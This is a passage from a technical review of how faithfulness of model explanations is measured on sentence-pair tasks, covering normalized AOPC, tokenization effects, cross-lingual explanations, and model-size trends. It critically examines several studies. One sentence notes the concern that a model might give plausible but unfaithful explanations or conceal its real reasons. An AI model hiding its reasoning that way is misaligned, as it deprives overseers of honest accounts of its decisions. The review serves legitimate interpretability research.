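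- **Confidence intervals that resample sentence pairs.** Draw as many pairs as the test set has, with replacement, and recalculate the difference between two methods on the same pairs. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95%. In SNLI, several pairs share a premise, so it is safer to draw premises and keep their pairs together. GMASK's lead of 0.009 over L2X on e-SNLI came from 2,000 pairs. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 from pair to pair (an invented but reasonable figure), the interval would be about 0.013 on either side and would include zero.

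## Comparing model families fairly

A faithfulness score that works well for one model can mislead when researchers use it to compare two. Comprehensiveness depends on both the explanation and how the model responds to missing words. If RoBERTa scores higher than BERT, its explanations may be more faithful, or its probabilities may fall further no matter which words are removed.

### What moves the score besides the explanation

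Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's probability falls when words are removed, so it cannot exceed the starting probability. A model that gives the guitar pair a 0.60 probability of contradiction can score at most 0.60, while one that starts at 0.98 can score higher.

How a model responds to badly damaged input also affects the comparison. Suppose two models both give a pair a 0.95 probability of "neutral". With most of the words masked, the first model still gives "neutral" 0.90, while the second gives each label about a third. The same explanation then gets a comprehensiveness of about 0.05 for the first model and 0.62 for the second.

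Accuracy affects the comparison less directly, because models with different accuracy label some pairs differently, and their average faithfulness scores then cover explanations of different answers. If one model answers "neutral" more often, and deleting words affects neutral answers less, its average will be lower. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models separately for each label, using only pairs to which both models give that label.

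Tokenization affects how much text a test removes. The Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant) is one token for a Spanish BERT and three for the multilingual BERT. Masking one token therefore hides the whole word from the Spanish model but only part of it from the multilingual model, which can probably predict the masked part. Removing whole words avoids this problem.

### Normalized AOPC

Two models can be alike in all these ways and still get different scores for equally good explanations. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two tiny linear models. Model 1 adds up effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from four features, and model 2 adds up 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when all the features are present, and the correct attribution for each is its list of effects. Removing the features one by one, largest effect first, lowers model 1's output by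 a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For model 2 the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but model 2's scores higher because the model relies on fewer features.

(This version of AOPC removes every feature and divides by their number. Removing features from the least important up gives the matching sufficiency score, for which lower is better.)

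Their solution is to compare each score with the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could give for the same model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

| Model and order of removal | AOPC | Possible range | NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, correct order | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model 2, correct order | 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 1.00 |
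| Model 2, top two features swapped | 0.775 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |

The swapped order is wrong, but its raw score is still higher than that of the perfect explanation of model 1. Normalization corrects this.

Interactions between features change the range even more. Edin and colleagues build one model that needs only one feature of a pair, such as "nobody" or "sleeping", and another that needs both, such as "guitar" and "banjo". AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.60 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so even the worst possible explanation of the second gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best possible explanation of the first. On NLI, a model that compares the two texts could look better explained than one that relies on interchangeable shortcuts, whatever the explanations contain.

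To find the exact limits, the researchers try every order of removal, which for the 15-word guitar pair would mean about 1.3 trillion orders. But the probability at each step depends only on which words are missing, so a program can run the model once on each of the 32,768 possible versions of the pair and work out the best and worst orders from the stored results. For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which extends a few promising orders one word at a time. Keeping five orders takes about 5 × N² runs for N words, or 1,125 for the guitar pair. For models trained on the news dataset AG News, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five, so researchers should raise the number until the limits stop changing.

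The highest possible AOPC also varies widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues used rank correlations, where 1 means an unchanged order, to measure how much normalization changed model rankings. For comprehensiveness, the correlation was 0.71 on SNLI and only 0.25 on AG News. For sufficiency on SNLI, it was 1.0. The study's twelve models were spread over five training datasets, so the SNLI ranking can contain only a few of them, and swapping just two would change the correlation a lot.

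The ranking of attribution methods for one model usually changed less, although on SNLI the correlations were 0.81 and 0.86 rather than 1. All methods share the same limits on a single sentence pair, so normalization preserves their order there. It can still reorder their averages, because pairs with a narrow range count for more after normalization.

The paper lists eleven studies that compared raw AOPC between models, including Hase and colleagues' work on training with masked inputs. Differences between the models' AOPC limits don't affect that study's ranking of LIME and Anchors within each model, but they may partly explain why LIME's score changes from one model to the other.

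Normalization leaves at least two problems. The search for the highest AOPC can exploit a model's odd behaviour on broken sentences, as random search did in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, and then even a faithful explanation will score well below 1. Also, GPT-2, one of the four architectures, has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words in its input with an end-of-text marker. A difference between the scores of GPT-2 and BERT could therefore come from the replacement token.

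### Models for one language and for many

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models. They trained the models on three tasks in each of five languages. Six of the 15 tasks use sentence pairs: XNLI in Spanish, French and Hindi, a Hindi NLI dataset based on BBC news, and PAWS-X, a translated version of PAWS, in Spanish and French. The five attribution methods were attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

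They rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the fall in probability on an all-zero input, then divided each by the score for random words. For both scores, a result above 1 is better than random. The rescaling removes some of the effect of confidence but not the effect of different limits. The outputs of both linear models above fall from 1.0 to 0 when every feature is missing, so rescaling would leave their comprehensiveness at 0.75 and 0.90.

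Over all 15 tasks, the attributions generally scored lower with XLM-R than with single-language RoBERTa, and higher with multilingual BERT than with single-language BERT. On the sentence-pair tasks, average comprehensiveness with either kind of BERT was about 0.99 to 1.03. The attributions were therefore hardly better than random words, which makes these tasks much less useful for comparing the BERT models. The next table gives the averages over the five methods for RoBERTa and XLM-R.

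| Task | Accuracy, RoBERTa | Accuracy, XLM-R | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi XNLI | 63.1% | 72.4% | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| French XNLI | 73.2% | 78.9% | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| French PAWS-X | 86.8% | 87.8% | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Spanish XNLI | 79.6% | 79.6% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Spanish PAWS-X | 88.3% | 87.2% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Hindi BBC NLI | 80.9% | 78.9% | 0.90 | 1.10 |

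RoBERTa's lead in comprehensiveness is largest where it is furthest behind in accuracy, and it disappears on the two tasks where RoBERTa is more accurate. Sufficiency follows the same pattern less closely. Six tasks are too few to prove a connection, but a weak model may rely on a few cue words. Relying on fewer words raises comprehensiveness, as it did for the linear models, so the worse model would score higher because it is simpler.

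Zhao and Aletras put most of the gap down to tokenization. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26% of the words in their English data, compared with 8% for RoBERTa's. Across English, Spanish and French, the more a multilingual model split words relative to its single-language counterpart, the less faithful its attributions were relative to that counterpart's, with correlations of −0.86 for sufficiency and −0.91 for comprehensiveness. But these correlations come from only six points, one for each language and pair of models. The XLM-R scores used to calculate them also match those the paper reports elsewhere for XLM-R large, which has more than four times as many parameters as RoBERTa. The correlations therefore don't separate the effect of tokenization from that of model size.

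A second experiment separates them better. The researchers gave the smaller XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokenizer and new word vectors to match, but kept its other weights. Comprehensiveness for attention on the three French tasks rose from 1.09 to 1.39, compared with 1.57 for French RoBERTa. Tokenization clearly affects the score, but it is harder to tell whether it affects faithfulness, because the test removes 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and those percentages cover different amounts of text under different tokenizers. Also, one of the three tasks is sentiment analysis, where French RoBERTa had by far its largest lead (2.03 against 0.98 for attention). Repeating the test on only XNLI and PAWS-X, and removing whole words instead of tokens, would give a clearer answer.

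The soft scores that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023 showed almost no gap between single-language and multilingual models. There may be no real difference, but I would not rely on this result because the scores look strangely regular. Average soft comprehensiveness was about 1.20 in English, 1.15 in Spanish, 1.10 in French and 1.00 in Chinese and Hindi for nearly every model. It is hard to see what property of the explanations would depend on the language and on almost nothing else.

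### Explanations in another language

Users can also ask a multilingual model for an explanation in a different language from the input. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, translated e-SNLI into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to give a label, copy the input words that served as evidence, and write a short explanation in either the input language or English. The evidence always stayed in the input language, so the researchers could mask it and check whether the label changed.

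On Hindi pairs, masking the evidence changed Qwen's label 71.9% of the time when the model explained itself in Hindi, but only 46.1% when it used English. The drop was smaller on Chinese pairs, from 57.7% to 50.7% for Qwen and from 63.5% to 57.3% for Llama. Accuracy on e-SNLI differed by only half a percentage point on average, so the language instruction mainly affected which words the models cited.

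Sufficiency moved in the opposite direction. For Qwen in Hindi, the cited words alone preserved the label 25.3% of the time with Hindi explanations and 38.7% with English ones. Banerjee and colleagues see the combination of higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness as a sign that English explanations summarize the pair neatly without reflecting the decision. The fall in comprehensiveness is better evidence for this than the sufficiency results, which are weak support. If the three labels are about equally common, a model that gives the same answer to every masked input will preserve about a third of its labels, and the English, Chinese and Hindi sufficiency results all lie between 25% and 41%.

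Qwen's higher score in Hindi (71.9%) than in English (65.7%) does not reliably show that it explains itself better in Hindi, because it may cite more words in one language or respond differently to masked text in each. Comparing explanations in two languages for the same Hindi pairs avoids the second problem but not the first.

### Whether larger models explain themselves better

Siegel and colleagues have the broadest evidence on model size. They tested 75 models from 13 families, 41 instruction-tuned and 34 only pretrained, on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, using 20,000 word insertions per dataset and about 80,000 GPU hours. Among the instruction-tuned models, F-AUROC rose with size within each family, and all the faithfulness scores rose with accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5 models also had a better trade-off between hit rate and false alarm rate, so their higher scores did not come only from writing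 longer explanations.

Comparing instruction-tuned models with pretrained ones was less conclusive. Pretrained models had the highest phi-CCT scores on e-SNLI, and instruction-tuned models had the highest on ECQA. Explanation length seems to account for much of this difference. Pretrained models imitate the human explanations in their prompts, which are shorter than the instruction-tuned models' own explanations on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA. When the researchers plotted hit rates against false alarm rates, the two kinds of model often lay on the same curve.

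The trend with size may have little to do with self-knowledge. One e-SNLI hypothesis says that a teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. When researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer from neutral to contradiction, and its explanation mentioned the word. A competent model may change its answer mostly when an inserted word alters the meaning in a relevant way, and an explanation would naturally mention such a word. A weaker model may change its answer because of words like "greyish", which no sensible explanation would include. To test this, researchers could compare models only on insertions that change every model's answer, and separate the insertions that change the correct label from those that don't.

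Siegel and colleagues raise the related concern that, on common-sense tasks, the reason that sounds best to a person may also be the one an accurate model uses. A model could then give faithful explanations just by imitating people, and the trend might not continue on tasks where a model would conceal its reasons.

### Faithfulness or skill at editing

Kalyvas and colleagues found an even stronger trend with model size when models had to edit an input to change their own answer. They reduced e-SNLI to two labels, entailment and no entailment. Averaged over three prompts, the share of edits that worked rose from 0.198 for the 1B Llama model to 0.885 for the 70B one, and from 0.514 for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.936 for the 72B one. Over e-SNLI and film reviews together, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. With the basic prompt, however, some larger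 models did slightly worse than smaller ones on e-SNLI, including the 3B Llama model compared with the 1B one (0.207 against 0.224) and the 72B Qwen model compared with the 32B one (0.937 against 0.947).

Copying the premise was one way to get a high flip rate without self-knowledge. More generally, a model only needs to write a text for which the other label is correct and then label that text correctly. If it writes such a text 95% of the time and labels texts correctly 93% of the time, and the errors are independent, its answer will change in 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 89% of cases, about the same as for the 70B Llama model.

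The low scores are also hard to interpret as unfaithfulness. A model that answered at random would change its answer half the time, so 0.198 probably means that the 1B model tends to repeat one answer or makes edits that do very little. The prompt's wording may also have hurt small models. Models were asked whether a statement "entails from" a paragraph. In the paper's example, the paragraph describes an animal running outside, the statement describes a dog chasing a ball across a grassy field, and the model answers "yes", even though only the statement entails the paragraph.

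Kalyvas and colleagues point out that larger models also make more of their edits to words that people marked as evidence. On e-SNLI, the share of such edits roughly doubled between the smallest and largest Llama models, from 0.257 to 0.505, and rose from 0.341 to 0.498 for Qwen. But a model that is better at editing would also do this, since those words determine the correct label.

Exchanging edits between models would help separate skill at editing from self-knowledge. If the 70B Llama model changes its answer as often after Qwen's edits as after its own, on pairs that both models labelled the same way, the flip rate measures skill at editing. If a model changes its answer more often after its own edits, that would be evidence of self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results show that larger models are better at the task but not that they are more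 faithful.

### Why the size trends disagree

Other studies found no steady improvement with size. In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help to predict a model's other answers. The gain rose with every step in size among six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. The rate of explanations that misled all five predictors fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model they compared to 7.4% for the largest. But such explanations were about as common for GPT-5 nano (8.4%) as for GPT-5.2 (7.7%), and more common for Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%) than for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%). Mayne and colleagues describe the size results of Parcalabescu and Frank as mixed, and those of Matton and colleagues in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) as negative.

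The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of models. Siegel et al. and Kalyvas et al. included models with as few as 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, some of which could barely do the tasks or follow the required format. Mayne et al. suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops helping beyond a modest level of ability. Qwen's flip rate levels off above 32B, which fits this suggestion, although a score close to 1 has little room to rise. Parcalabescu and Frank's models often performed close to chance on e-SNLI, so their results provide little evidence about competent models.

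The tasks and scores also differ. An insertion test on e-SNLI checks whether the explanation mentions one added word, and understanding the sentence well helps a model pass. Predicting how a model will judge a slightly different patient or employee requires an explanation that conveys how the model weighs several facts. A model can improve on the insertion test without its explanations becoming more useful for prediction, and the reverse is also possible.

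Zhao and Aletras also report a negative trend, but for attributions, which are computed by an external method rather than written by the model. The overall sufficiency gap to RoBERTa grew from 0.100 for the smaller XLM-R to 0.186 for XLM-R large, while the comprehensiveness gap stayed about the same. Results on the six sentence-pair tasks were inconsistent. Comprehensiveness was lower for the large model on five tasks with attention, but higher on five with gradient times input. Even a clear negative result would not contradict Siegel and colleagues, because a larger model could be better at describing itself even if it is harder to describe with one number per word.

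### Removing layers from the same model

Pruning changes a model's size without changing its tokenizer or training data. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models). They explained the models' answers with LIME and KernelSHAP. Across eight datasets, comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse and sometimes fluctuated a lot, even when accuracy was stable. Matching two models on accuracy is therefore not enough to make their faithfulness scores comparable.

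Only one of the datasets, RTE, is an NLI task. It has 277 pairs and two labels, and the unpruned Llama 2 classified just 63% of the pairs correctly, so the general finding is weak evidence about NLI. Tropeano and colleagues also scored the words of the task prompt along with those of the input. Removing the top-ranked words could therefore delete part of the instructions, and the model's confidence might fall because the prompt no longer specified the task. The scores are not normalized, so some of the changes may come from different limits on the scores each model can get rather than from worse explanations.

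### Which models the findings cover

| Study | Models | Sentence-pair tasks | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | SNLI | normalization can change the ranking of models |
| Zhao and Aletras | BERT, RoBERTa and their multilingual versions | XNLI, PAWS-X, Hindi BBC NLI | gaps vary with the task and attribution method |
| Siegel and colleagues | open models up to Qwen2.5; Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 | e-SNLI | scores rise with size within families |
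| Kalyvas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 | e-SNLI | flip rate rises with size, but not at every step |
| Mayne and colleagues | Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 | none | scores rise in two open families, with no clear trend in proprietary ones |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | translated e-SNLI | English explanations can cite less necessary evidence |
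| Tropeano and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 3 | RTE | pruning can change the scores without changing accuracy |

None of these studies tests a current frontier model on NLI or paraphrase identification. The newest proprietary models with e-SNLI results are Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, all several generations old. Mayne and colleagues tested more recent models, but newer ones have replaced those too, and the tasks were different.

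Running the existing tests on a frontier model may reveal little. Mayne and colleagues argue that tests which look for reasoning errors or for answers that change under artificial edits become less informative as models improve. If inserting a random adjective almost never changes the answer, thousands of insertions may produce only a handful of cases that are useful for testing the explanations. A useful comparison would need pairs that are still difficult for strong models, and enough changed answers from every model.
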